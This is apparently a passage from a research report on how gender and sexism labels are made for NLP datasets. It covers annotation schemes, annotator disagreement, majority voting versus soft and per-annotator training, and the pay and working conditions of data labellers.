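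Under the guidelines, workers should not treat words such as "nurse", "soldier" and "jewelry" as signs of gender, but they should use what they know about famous people. In one example, a sentence describing Elon Musk as a billionaire entrepreneur is labeled male, although his name is the only gendered word in it. A worker who had never heard of him would have to guess from "Elon" or choose "neutral". For passages about less famous people, the label will therefore depend on what each worker knows.

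Mousavian and colleagues also treat the labels as a measure of bias. Under their guidelines, advice for women who want to lose weight is labelled "female", and their fairness measure counts it as biased towards women. But advice for women isn't necessarily unfair to men. A developer who removed all the "male" and "female" passages to make training data fairer would also remove ordinary information about men's and women's health.

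Annotators may find it hard to ignore stereotypes even when instructed to. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, collected 316 descriptions of people's appearance, of the kind that developers recommend as a neutral alternative to "he" or "she". They asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to use each description for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. For 53% of the descriptions, the ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others. This suggests that a passage with no gendered words can still give readers the impression of a woman or a man. The study doesn't show how the raters themselves would label a passage, because they were asked what other people would say.

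*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) describes a narrower annotation task. Language models wrote feminine, masculine and neutral sentences, and two graduate students checked 200 sentences from each of two datasets. The students answered yes or no to whether each sentence matched its label, contained conflicting gender markers, and was grammatical. They found conflicting markers in at most 3% of sentences and agreed with each other on at least 96%. The task was fairly easy, because the students could see the intended label and the models had written the sentences to fit it.

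The rule on conflicting markers would cause more trouble with ordinary writing because it covers any sentence with markers from more than one of the three categories. Read literally, it includes "The waitress thanked her brother", where the markers refer to two people, and "The actress said they were tired", which could accurately describe one person. A developer who used the rule as a filter would remove some of the few examples from which a model could learn that second usage.

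### Male, female and everyone else

Nguyen et al. and Flekova et al. offered annotators only "male" and "female". A third option such as "neutral" or "unknown" lets annotators avoid guessing, but it groups non-binary people with people whose gender nobody has mentioned.

Civil Comments, the collection of news-site comments that Goyal and colleagues drew on for their toxicity study, has a more detailed set of gender labels. For part of the collection, annotators marked whether each comment mentioned men, women, transgender people or another gender, and could mark more than one. The dataset stores the share of annotators who chose each identity. These labels describe the people a comment mentions, not the person who wrote it. A developer can use them to check whether a toxicity classifier flags harmless comments about transgender people more often than harmless comments about men, which would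 be impossible if the only labels were "male" and "female".

If a form offers only "male" and "female", an annotator must mislabel a non-binary person or leave them out. A classifier trained on those labels can never classify that person correctly, and test data labeled with the same two options won't reveal the problem.

Cao and Daumé examined how assumptions about gender affect coreference, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In "Alex met Maria after she finished work", an annotator who assumes that Alex is a man will link "she" to Maria without considering Alex. To measure how much annotators depend on such assumptions, Cao and Daumé asked crowd workers whom the pronoun referred to in Wikipedia passages with one pronoun and two names. The researchers then hid different clues, such as by changing "she" to "they", "sister" to "sibling" or a first name to an initial.

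Workers made significantly more mistakes when the pronouns were neutral, and names also affected their accuracy. Hiding words such as "sister" made no significant difference. Workers were evidently matching the pronoun to the gender they assumed each person had. This usually works, but it fails when someone uses a pronoun the worker doesn't expect. Some of the extra mistakes may have happened simply because "they" can also be plural and few people are used to newer pronouns such as "xey".

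Cao and Daumé also tested five coreference programs on 95 documents that included many transgender and non-binary people. The programs detected at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she" and about 90% of the uses of "they", but on average only 13% of the uses of newer pronouns such as "ze". Two programs detected none of the newer pronouns. All five programs are old, so this is weak evidence about current language models. The results also don't prove that binary labels caused the failures, because a program may have used a fixed list of pronouns that left out "ze". Either way, the developers had not allowed for people who use these pronouns. In Cao and Daumé's review of the field, 93% of the 84 papers that dealt with gender as a social category treated it as binary.

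### The case against small categories

Researchers often defend a form with only two gender options on practical grounds. If few people choose a third option, the results for them will be too uncertain to use. Orlikowski and colleagues had this problem with 23 non-binary annotators among about 5,000. Cao and Daumé had a similar problem, because even their specially chosen documents contained too few cases of misgendering to affect the programs' scores significantly. A 2019 competition based on Civil Comments measured bias only for identities with more than 500 examples in the test data, so it covered "male" and "female" but not "transgender" or "other gender".

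More data may not solve the whole problem. Wan and colleagues collected similar numbers of ratings for all three genders, but their raters were least consistent about non-binary people. One likely reason is that people share fewer fixed ideas about how a non-binary person looks.

Privacy is a stronger objection. If a dataset shows that one of its eight annotators is non-binary, the other seven may be able to work out who it is. A label attached to a named writer could reveal something the writer has told only friends. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that methods for inferring personal attributes from text could be misused for profiling or surveillance, although their dataset contains only invented texts.

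These are good reasons to limit what a project publishes, but weaker reasons to limit what people can answer. An organiser can merge a third category with another or withhold it before releasing the data, but nobody can recover an answer that the form didn't allow. Private records can leak, though, so a project that has no use for people's gender shouldn't ask for it.

Adding a "non-binary" option would do little to improve a task in which annotators guess gender. Players in the Dutch game could hardly have recognised a non-binary user from 20 tweets unless the user had mentioned being non-binary, and the option would have encouraged new stereotypes. An "unknown" option would have been more useful in that game.

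### Dr Alex Kim under three schemes

Suppose annotators have to label the gender of the doctor in this sentence: "Dr Alex Kim thanked the nurse and said they would be back on Monday." Kim is non-binary, uses "they", and says so on the hospital's website, but the annotators see only the sentence.

When a text doesn't state a doctor's gender, annotators who can choose only "male" or "female" have to guess. A name like "Alex" doesn't help, since You et al. list it among their gender-neutral replacements for names like Mary and John. If two of three annotators picture doctors as men, the majority label will be "male". Similarly, if a text mentions Kim and a nurse, an annotator who has to decide whom "they" refers to will probably choose both rather than one of them. From many labels like these, a model could learn that doctors are men and that "they" never means one person.

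The sentence is neutral under Mousavian and colleagues' rules because neither "Dr" nor "nurse" counts as a sign of gender. A model could learn from this not to infer gender from a job. But a sentence about the weather would also be neutral, so the model can't learn from the label that some people are non-binary.

A third scheme could offer "male", "female", "non-binary" and "unknown", and record the evidence for each answer. Annotators would choose "unknown" from the sentence alone, and "non-binary, self-described" if they were allowed to check the website. The second label is right about Kim, but a model trained on it with only the sentence as input might learn that people called Alex are non-binary. With the evidence recorded, a developer could use "unknown" to train a model on single sentences, and "non-binary, self-described" to test whether a chatbot given Kim's web page uses the right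 pronoun.

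## Disagreement over sexism and what majority voting discards

Most projects that collect several labels for a comment keep only one. Whether they lose anything depends on why the annotators disagreed. If one of three annotators clicked the wrong button, a majority vote corrects the mistake. But if the dissenting annotator understood the comment and the guidelines and has a lower threshold than the others for calling something sexist, the vote removes a considered judgement from the data.

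### Why annotators disagree

Error is the easiest cause to test for. Organisers can mix in comments with an obvious answer and count each annotator's mistakes, or show someone the same comment twice and see whether the answer changes. They can also ask experts to review disputed cases. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a paper that presents test sentences for hate speech classifiers, compared annotators' labels with those of language experts. In most languages the two differed on fewer than 5% of the sentences, and the experts found the vast majority of these cases came from annotators misapplying explicit written rules. But researchers wrote the sentences to test particular kinds of hate speech, so most have a clear answer. Error probably explains a smaller share of the disagreement on ordinary comments.

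Other comments have two reasonable readings, often because they are sarcastic or appear without the surrounding conversation. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) describes tasks in which annotators agree almost perfectly on some texts and split on others. If ambiguity causes the disagreement, showing annotators the conversation should raise agreement, and annotators may change their answers when they see the same comment again.

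Discussion can reveal gaps in annotation guidelines. For *ConvAbuse* (2021), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser had eight gender studies students label conversations between people and chatbots. The students were all in their early twenties and had similar training, but their agreement on sexism was only 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha). Some of them considered all sexual harassment sexist because it is rooted in misogyny. Others evidently didn't, because only about 22% of the examples labelled as sexual harassment were also labelled as sexist. One more sentence in the guidelines, saying whether sexual harassment always counts as sexism, could have settled the question.

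*Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review by Dutta, Banducci and Camargo, describes a project that held several rounds of discussion, worked through counterexamples and let annotators mark a case "unclear". As with the Danish team's meetings, higher agreement afterwards doesn't prove that the rule became clearer.

Finally, annotators may understand a comment and a rule in the same way but differ on how bad a remark must be before it counts as sexist. Their attitudes may be one reason. Different thresholds are the most likely explanation when annotators judge the same comments, get the obvious ones right and give the same answers when they see a comment again, but still apply the label at very different rates.

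### Three annotators for each dialect

MuDAS, the dataset that Bazaid and Zubiaga present in *What Majority Labels Hide* (November 2026), allows several of these tests at once. It contains 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, collected from 68 YouTube videos on subjects such as marriage, work and women's dress. Nine people labelled the comments, two men and one woman for each dialect.

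Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 clear cases among the comments. Individual annotators got between 95.3% and 100% of them right, and the majority was right every time. The researchers also repeated 96 comments in later batches, and annotators gave the same answer as before 93.4% of the time on average.

All three annotators agreed on 65.9% of the comments and split two to one on the other 34.1%. In a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two annotators chosen at random disagreed on 0.341 × 2/3 = 22.7% of comments. Annotators contradicted their own earlier answers only 6.6% of the time. If random slips caused all the disagreement, these two rates would be about the same, so most of the disagreement seems to reflect lasting differences between people.

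This comparison is limited because each annotator saw only 32 repeated comments and may have remembered some of them. An annotator who consistently misread part of the guidelines would also have passed the repetition test.

The lasting differences seem to come at least partly from how readily each annotator calls a comment sexist. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33.2% of the comments sexist, while another labelled 55.3% of the same comments sexist. Among the Egyptian annotators, the highest and lowest rates were only 3.8 percentage points apart. Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that the hidden clear cases can't show how annotators handle borderline comments.

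In every group, the two men could outvote the woman whenever they agreed. She could also join one man to outvote the other. If each annotator had been equally likely to be outvoted, the woman would have been outvoted on a third of the contested comments, or about 11% of all comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga don't report how often the woman was outvoted.

Even that number wouldn't show whether gender was the reason, because only one woman annotated each dialect. If the strictest Moroccan annotator was the woman, her low rate could reflect her gender, her religious beliefs or her personal habits. Comparing women across the dialects wouldn't help much, because there were only three and each judged different comments.

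### How the voting rule changes the data

The amount of sexism in MuDAS depends heavily on how many votes a comment needs:

| Votes needed for "sexist" | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 24.4% | 20.1% | 28.0% | 24.3% |
| At least two | 42.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% | 42.3% |
| At least one | 62.2% | 49.6% | 62.9% | 58.4% |

The same annotations make about 24% of the comments sexist if everyone must agree, 42% by majority and 58% if a single vote is enough. (None of these is an estimate for YouTube as a whole, because the researchers deliberately selected more comments that seemed likely to be sexist.)

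Someone who downloads only the majority labels also can't tell a narrow decision from a unanimous one. Of the comments that the majority labeled sexist, 43% had one annotator who disagreed. For those labeled not sexist, the figure was 28%.

### Three ways to train on the votes

A developer who has the individual votes can use them in training. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives to the label "sexist", and let *t* be the target it should learn. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy:

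penalty = −[t × ln(p) + (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)]

- **Hard labels:** The target *t* is 1 if most annotators chose "sexist" and 0 otherwise.
- **Soft labels:** The target is the share of annotators who chose "sexist".
- **One prediction per annotator:** The model produces a separate *p* for each annotator. That annotator's own label, 1 or 0, is the target, and training reduces all the penalties together. Researchers call this a perspectivist model.

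Suppose two of three annotators label the comment about delicate flowers as sexist. With a hard label, the penalty is 0.41 if the model predicts 0.67 and only 0.01 if it predicts 0.99, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With a soft label, the penalty is 1.54 if the model predicts 0.99 and is lowest, at 0.64, if it predicts two-thirds.

The soft label records how many annotators disagreed, but only the third method records who they were. If the woman in a MuDAS group dissented on one comment and a man dissented on the next, both comments could have a soft label of two-thirds.

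Bazaid and Zubiaga trained AraBERT and MARBERT, two Arabic language models, in all three ways. Both are encoders, fairly small models that developers often adapt for sorting text. The table gives the two models' average scores on 1,347 test comments from all three dialects. The first score compares the models' yes-or-no answers with the majority labels, using the same 0-to-1 measure as EDOS. The second is twice the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of "sexist" votes, so lower is better.

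| Training target | Match with majority label | Distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.765 | 0.496 |
| Soft labels | 0.774 | 0.462 |
| One prediction per annotator | 0.774 | 0.447 |

Models trained on the disagreement, by either method, did not differ significantly from those trained on hard labels in how well they matched the majority label, either in this test or in separate tests on each dialect. On average, they also came slightly closer to the annotators' votes.

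But with soft labels, the improvement on contested comments came at the expense of unanimous ones. When Bazaid and Zubiaga averaged MARBERT's predictions over three training runs, soft labels reduced its distance from the votes by 0.258 on contested comments and increased it by 0.104 on unanimous ones. Contested comments made up 30.7% of the test set, so the overall change was:

0.307 × (−0.258) + 0.693 × 0.104 ≈ −0.007

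The improvement on contested comments and the decline on the rest almost cancelled out. AraBERT showed the same pattern, with an improvement of 0.214 and a decline of 0.078.

This is probably because soft labels make a model less certain about everything. If it gives a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.95 to a comment that all three annotators found sexist, its yes-or-no answer is still right, but a filter that removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would leave that comment up.

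Models with one prediction per annotator changed less, and not always in the same direction. On the combined test set, MARBERT's predictions moved closer to the votes on contested comments without clearly getting worse elsewhere. When the researchers trained and tested the models on Saudi or Egyptian comments alone, the predictions moved further from the votes on contested comments.

None of the methods taught a model to recognise which comments people would disagree about. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best encoder was less certain about the contested one 67% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and a simple word-count model scored about 60%. A platform that sent only the model's uncertain cases to human moderators would therefore miss many contested comments.

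### Similar scores, opposite errors

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. They gave it the annotators' definition of sexism and 24 labelled examples, then asked for a yes or no on each comment. It scored 0.799 against the majority labels, only a little above the 0.771 of AraBERT trained on hard labels. The two kinds of model made very different mistakes, though. The ranges below cover the three dialects and the combined test set:

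| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Encoders trained on hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments called sexist, relative to the majority label | 1.14 to 1.49 times | 0.91 to 1.10 times |
| Share of errors that were false positives | 71–86% | 42–58% |
| Share missed of comments that all three annotators called sexist | 3–11% | 12–26% |

One coder sorted 245 of the errors by subject. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 89 comments that both encoders got right. Of these, 35 gave religious advice or advice about modesty, such as telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 as not sexist. Another 22 of the 89 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law.

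The encoders missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. In 21 of them, the sexist generalisation was part of a longer comment, and another 20 praised or prescribed traditional roles, such as a wife's duty to obey. All three annotators had labelled 35 of the 73 as sexist, so disagreement among annotators can't explain all the misses.

The coder looked only at errors, so these counts don't measure how often a model gets religious advice wrong. They suggest that the choice of model would matter to users. A filter based on GPT-5.6 Terra might remove religious discussion that local readers find acceptable, while the encoders would probably leave more patronising comments online.

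Calling all these answers errors also assumes that the majority was right. The 245 errors included 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled not sexist. One annotator had called 14 of them sexist, so a model that agreed with that annotator was marked wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra and the encoders were marked wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments, compared with 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. An annotator picked at random would also disagree with the majority on a third of the contested comments.

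### Six annotators per tweet

EXIST, a series of competitions in detecting sexism in English and Spanish posts, has used every annotator's label since 2023. Six crowd workers, chosen to vary in gender and age, judged each tweet. According to *Bilingual Sexism Classification* (2024), competing teams receive all six labels, along with each annotator's gender, age group, ethnicity, education and country.

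*Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of scoring the teams' models. In hard scoring, a label needs at least four of the six votes, so tweets with a 3–3 split are left out. Soft scoring includes those tweets with a target of 0.5, and a model does best if it predicts the exact share of annotators who chose each label.

The official measure, the Information Contrast Measure, gives more credit for getting a rare label right. If 40% of tweets were sexist, a model would earn −log₂(0.4) = 1.32 points for correctly labelling one of them and −log₂(0.6) = 0.74 for correctly labelling a harmless one. The soft version scores predictions by how rare a level of agreement is, so correctly predicting that nearly everyone will call a tweet sexist earns more than correctly predicting that a few people will.

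The scoring method can change which model looks best. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that the team ranked first in hard scoring in 2023 came 14th to 16th in soft scoring. When the organisers scored models against the full range of votes, the best model that gave yes-or-no answers scored 57.3, and the best model that gave probabilities scored 64.2.

Ranks in soft and hard scoring are hard to compare because fewer teams enter the soft competition. In 2025, 87 teams submitted yes-or-no answers on whether tweets were sexist, and only 30 submitted probabilities. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes a model trained on soft labels for memes. The model ranked 40th in soft scoring and 49th in hard scoring, a difference that is hard to interpret for the same reason.

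Some of the disagreement in EXIST may come from its definition of sexism. A tweet counts as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. One of the organisers' examples is a complaint that, as usual, the woman was the one who gave up her job for the family. Under the MuDAS guidelines, such criticism would not count as sexist, and an EXIST annotator who used the word in its everyday sense might also label it not sexist.

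For the TikTok videos added in 2025, Plaza and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with eight trained students, who worked in pairs of one man and one woman. Neither member of a pair can outvote the other, so a disagreement leaves no majority. CLEF's *EXIST* page for 2026 announces new data, including heart rate and eye movements, recorded from people who see potentially sexist posts. Sensors might pick up discomfort that a yes-or-no answer misses, but a faster heartbeat doesn't show that someone considers a post sexist.

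### Strict and lenient annotators

Individual EXIST 2024 annotators labelled between 10.5% and 93% of their English tweets sexist. Each of the 58 groups judged a different set of about 57 tweets, but this is unlikely to explain the whole range. If everyone had used the same threshold and the organisers had assigned tweets at random, about 95% of annotators would have labelled between 29% and 55% of their tweets sexist. Differences between the annotators, including how carefully they worked, probably explain much of the remaining range.

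Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues sorted these annotators by behaviour in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (August 2026). They used each person's rate of "sexist" labels, agreement with the majority, and balance between the two answers. They settled on three clusters:

| Cluster | Annotators | Average share of tweets labelled sexist |
|---|---|---|
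| Low | 75 | 22% |
| Middle | 224 | 44% |
| High | 49 | 64% |

Gender did not significantly predict an annotator's cluster, and neither did age, ethnicity, education or country. Each cluster was split almost evenly between women and men. However, an annotator could be placed in the high cluster just because they received more sexist tweets, which would make any real link with gender harder to detect.

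Only 29.7% of the tweets had annotators from all three clusters, so a borderline tweet's majority label could depend on which six annotators received it. Majority voting can't correct this, because the people who might have changed the result never saw the tweet.

Mohammadi and colleagues then trained a separate language model to imitate each cluster of annotators. At first the models labelled 21%, 43% and 65% of new tweets sexist, very close to the annotators' own rates. After further training on only the tweets that had divided the clusters, the low cluster's model labelled 1.5% of tweets sexist and the high cluster's model labelled 95%.

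On the tweets that divided the clusters, the low cluster tended to answer "not sexist" and the high cluster "sexist", so each model learned to give its own cluster's usual answer almost every time. When the researchers added tweets on which the clusters agreed, the rates returned to 23% and 55%. A developer who wants to preserve a minority view could easily exaggerate it by training a model only on disputed tweets.

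### Where the EDOS annotators split

EDOS shows that disagreement can be high even among trained women who follow the same written definition. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025), in *Explaining Matters*, counted how often the three annotators chose the same one of 11 types for the 970 sexist comments in the test set. These are some of their results:

| Type | Comments | All three agreed | Two agreed | All three differed |
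|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual slurs and insults | 182 | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Descriptive attacks | 205 | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| Gender stereotypes and supposedly fixed differences | 119 | 8% | 35% | 57% |
| Backhanded compliments | 18 | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| Threats of harm | 16 | 0% | 56% | 44% |

Across all 11 types, the three annotators agreed on about 18% of the comments and gave three different answers on about 35%. Some of this disagreement may have been about whether a comment was sexist at all. Annotators also have many more ways to differ when choosing among 11 types than when answering yes or no.

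Agreement was highest on slurs, where annotators could look for a particular word. It was very low on backhanded compliments, such as the one about delicate flowers, although 18 comments are too few for a precise estimate. All the annotators were women, so differences between women and men can't explain these disagreements.

When labeling the type of sexism, Kirk and colleagues accepted a label if two annotators agreed and otherwise asked an expert. An expert must therefore have decided the type of roughly a third of the sexist test comments. A model that scores well on backhanded compliments has mainly learned to predict how the experts classified them.

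### What other datasets keep

EDOS, EXIST and MuDAS make each annotator's labels available, so other researchers can check what the final labels leave out. Most datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues combine several annotations into one label, most often by a simple majority vote, and disagreements were settled in meetings for only eight. For 13 datasets, a single person labelled each example for at least part of the work, so any disagreement over those examples would have gone unrecorded.

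The survey also found that 78 of the datasets give no demographic information about their annotators, so users of those datasets can't tell whether the outvoted annotators were mostly women. Only six datasets give annotators' sexual orientation and only three give their political leanings, so users are even less likely to learn whether the outvoted annotators had different politics from the majority.

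### When a single label is necessary

Even when annotators disagree about a comment, a moderator has to either leave it up or remove it, and people who post similar comments can reasonably expect the same decision. Wang and colleagues accept a single final label for prescriptive annotation but not for descriptive annotation.

Voting is also a good protection against random mistakes. If three annotators are each right about 90% of comments and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right more often:

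0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, or 97.2%

The clear cases in MuDAS fit this pattern, since individuals averaged 98.3% correct and the majority made no mistakes. Without a vote or some other check, a careless click would count as a genuine point of view.

The calculation assumes that each comment has a correct label and that annotators don't tend to miss the same things. If two of the three never notice patronising compliments, the third will be outvoted on every one.

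A project can keep the individual votes alongside a final label, or it can let the people who use the data choose the label, as Krenn and colleagues did with the Austrian newspaper comments. Suppose a platform considers it twice as harmful to remove an acceptable comment as to leave a sexist one online. If *p* is the probability that a comment is sexist, the expected harm is 2 × (1 − *p*) from removing it and *p* from leaving it up. The platform should remove the comment only if *p* is above two-thirds.

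A support forum for women who have experienced abuse might weigh the harms the other way round and remove any comment with p above one-third. Both could start from the same annotations and use the share of "sexist" votes to estimate p, though three votes per comment would give only a very rough estimate. If the dataset contained only majority labels, its makers would already have set the threshold at one-half for both.

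## How pay, time pressure and exposure to abuse affect the labels

Majority voting can't correct mistakes that annotators share, and annotators may well make the same mistakes if they are all hurrying, all unsure of the rules or all numb from reading abuse.

Researchers and journalists have documented working conditions far better than they have documented the effects of those conditions on labels:

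| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Do many people who produce labels work under poor conditions? | Extensive: surveys, interviews, payslips and company documents from several countries |
| Do those conditions make labels worse? | Some: a few experiments and observational studies, mostly of other kinds of label |
| Do they change labels about gender? | Very little: mainly a small repetition check in one sexism dataset |

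Poor conditions are a serious problem for workers even if every label is correct. Harm to workers doesn't prove that their labels are wrong, let alone that labels about sexism are wrong in a particular direction. Anyone predicting those errors has to reason mostly from other kinds of work.

### Speed targets and pay per task

Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student, studied how social media moderators in India make decisions, partly by watching their screens. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), they had to review around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds per item if they took no breaks. They commonly chose the quickest decision. On some platforms, removing an item took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also put off complex cases, and used tools that remove flagged words because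 this was quicker than judging the item themselves.

This is fairly direct evidence that time pressure changes decisions, although the university's summary includes no error rates and doesn't cover sexism. In a forum with a rule against sexism, the same shortcuts would cause both wrongful removals and missed violations. For example, a word filter would remove a woman's joking use of a slur about herself but miss the comment about delicate flowers.

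Payment by the task also gives people a reason to hurry, since an annotator paid per comment earns nothing extra for reading a sarcastic one twice. *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, an article from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), draws on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines. Many had no fixed salary and lost money when they missed targets they considered unrealistic.

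American data workers describe similar pressure. The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 workers and conducted 15 in-depth interviews. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

The workers' median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for time without tasks. With three unpaid hours of waiting a week, a worker with the median wage and hours would earn about $13.60 per hour at the computer, and with eight, about $11.80. After a long unpaid wait, a worker has a strong reason to accept whatever task appears, even if it is upsetting or the instructions make little sense.

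The union campaigns for these workers, so it has a stake in the results. The survey is still useful evidence of what the workers experienced, but a worker's opinion that a time limit is too short doesn't show how many labeling errors the limit caused.

### Unclear scoring and the fear of losing work

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the organiser of a task can reject a worker's answers and refuse to pay for them. Rejections also lower the worker's approval rate, which many organisers use to decide who may take their tasks. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) analysed 148 usable responses to a survey of workers in the United States about this system.

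Of the workers, 22.4% said that an organiser had unfairly rejected their work because they answered too quickly. A minimum time doesn't necessarily make people think harder, because 41.5% said they spent the extra time on other things. Maximum times can waste careful work. One worker described putting a lot of effort into a task, then finding that time had run out and they could no longer submit their answers.

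Fear of rejection could make labels of sexism too uniform. If a woman believes that the organiser will reject anyone who often disagrees with the majority, she might label the delicate-flowers comment harmless even though she finds it sexist, because she expects the others to do so. The organiser might then take the higher agreement as a sign of quality. According to GIZ, some employers' software monitors keystrokes, errors and output in real time, which would probably add to the pressure to give the expected answer. This effect is a prediction, because Huang and colleagues asked about workers' effort and honesty but didn't compare their labels.

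Distrust also affects what annotators report about themselves. In the same survey, 41.5% said that questions about gender cause them to answer untruthfully, often because they worry about privacy. Untruthful answers are a problem for studies that compare women's and men's labels, although the figure doesn't mean that 41.5% lie every time.

Suppose a study has equal numbers of women and men, and the women label 10 percentage points more of the comments as sexist than the men do. If a random 10% of each group reported the other gender, the measured gap would shrink to 8 points. If 20% did, it would shrink to 6. False answers could therefore partly explain why measured differences between women and men are often small.

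### Short training and little information

In the American survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. An untrained annotator labelling sexism will probably rely on an everyday idea of it, which may include insults but not patronising praise.

Workers often know little about the purpose of their labels. BehanBox, an Indian news site, cites Priyam Vadaliya, who has researched data work, on online advertisements that don't explain the task, hours, payment system or final customer. When Huang and colleagues asked workers what would have helped with confusing questions, 69.1% chose the purpose of the question, more than chose any other kind of information. An annotator who doesn't know whether a filter will protect children or moderate political debate can't easily judge how strict to be.

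Secrecy makes it harder to challenge a bad instruction. Platforms often treat moderators' guidelines as trade secrets, and many data workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so they can't ask an outside expert about a doubtful rule. Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions*, a summary of a 2023 Guardian report on moderators in Hyderabad, India, mentions managers who told moderators to leave up content the moderators would rather have removed, such as animal killings. The managers may have been applying the platform's policy correctly. But if someone used the records as training data, the label would look like the moderator's own judgement because the objection wouldn't be recorded.

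The outsourcing industry describes its training more favourably. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator* draws on research with leaders of Indian moderation companies and policy specialists at the American platforms that hire them. It describes rigorous training that helps moderators understand Western clients and concludes that accusations of cultural bias are largely unsupported.

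Executives know what training their companies provide, but they also have a reason to defend it. Some companies may train people well while others don't, so the executives' account and the workers' complaints could both be accurate. A better test would be to give Indian and American moderators the same comments and rules, then have reviewers assess the decisions without knowing who made them.

### The workers who labelled sexual abuse for OpenAI

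In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, draws on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI confirmed that the labels contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it built into ChatGPT.

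Around three dozen people worked on the project, in three teams. Sama disputed much of what they told Perrigo:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

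The disagreement about workload matters for label quality because it affects how long workers had to read each passage. A worker would have had just over two minutes per passage with 250 passages a shift, and almost eight with 70. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Reading 1,000 words takes more than four minutes at 240 words a minute, so a worker with 250 passages could have finished the longest ones only by spending less time on others.

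Skimming is particularly risky when a story changes partway through. In March 2022, a woman on the project was labelling an explicit story in which a villain rapes Batman's sidekick, Robin, who later begins to respond. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether the story counted as sexual violence. The document contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

A labeller who skimmed the ending might have missed the rape. Without an answer from OpenAI, even careful labellers could have reached different decisions. Some might have assumed that a victim who responds has consented, and if enough labels reflected that belief, the classifier could learn it. The victim in this story is male, but the same labels could affect how a filter treats stories about the rape of women.

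The pay system also gave workers conflicting incentives. Most earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for meeting targets that included accuracy and speed. The explicit-content bonus added about 40% to the basic salary, so asking for less disturbing work would have been expensive.

OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors' salaries. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said that it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

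Sama ended all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said its staff had raised concerns about a separate project to collect images, after OpenAI sent instructions that mentioned illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Workers said their managers told them the reason was bad publicity about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

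Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. Some told managers that they had relied on the work to support their families. All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting psychological harm. The article documents this harm and a plausible cause of labeling errors, but it does not measure label accuracy.

### Distress and numbness

Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data worker, spent eight hours a day labelling what happened in each frame of pornographic videos. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, he describes developing insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and eventually feeling nothing when he saw a naked person. He has also written about the work for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. He is now secretary general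 of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against restrictive non-disclosure agreements.

After his labelling shift, Asia had a second job as the hidden human behind sex chatbots. Software assigned him personas, and he had to act like a woman when he talked to a man and like a man when he talked to a woman. If a company trained a chatbot on such conversations, the lines labelled as a woman's could be a man's idea of what male customers wanted to hear. Checking the labels wouldn't solve this, because they would match the female persona.

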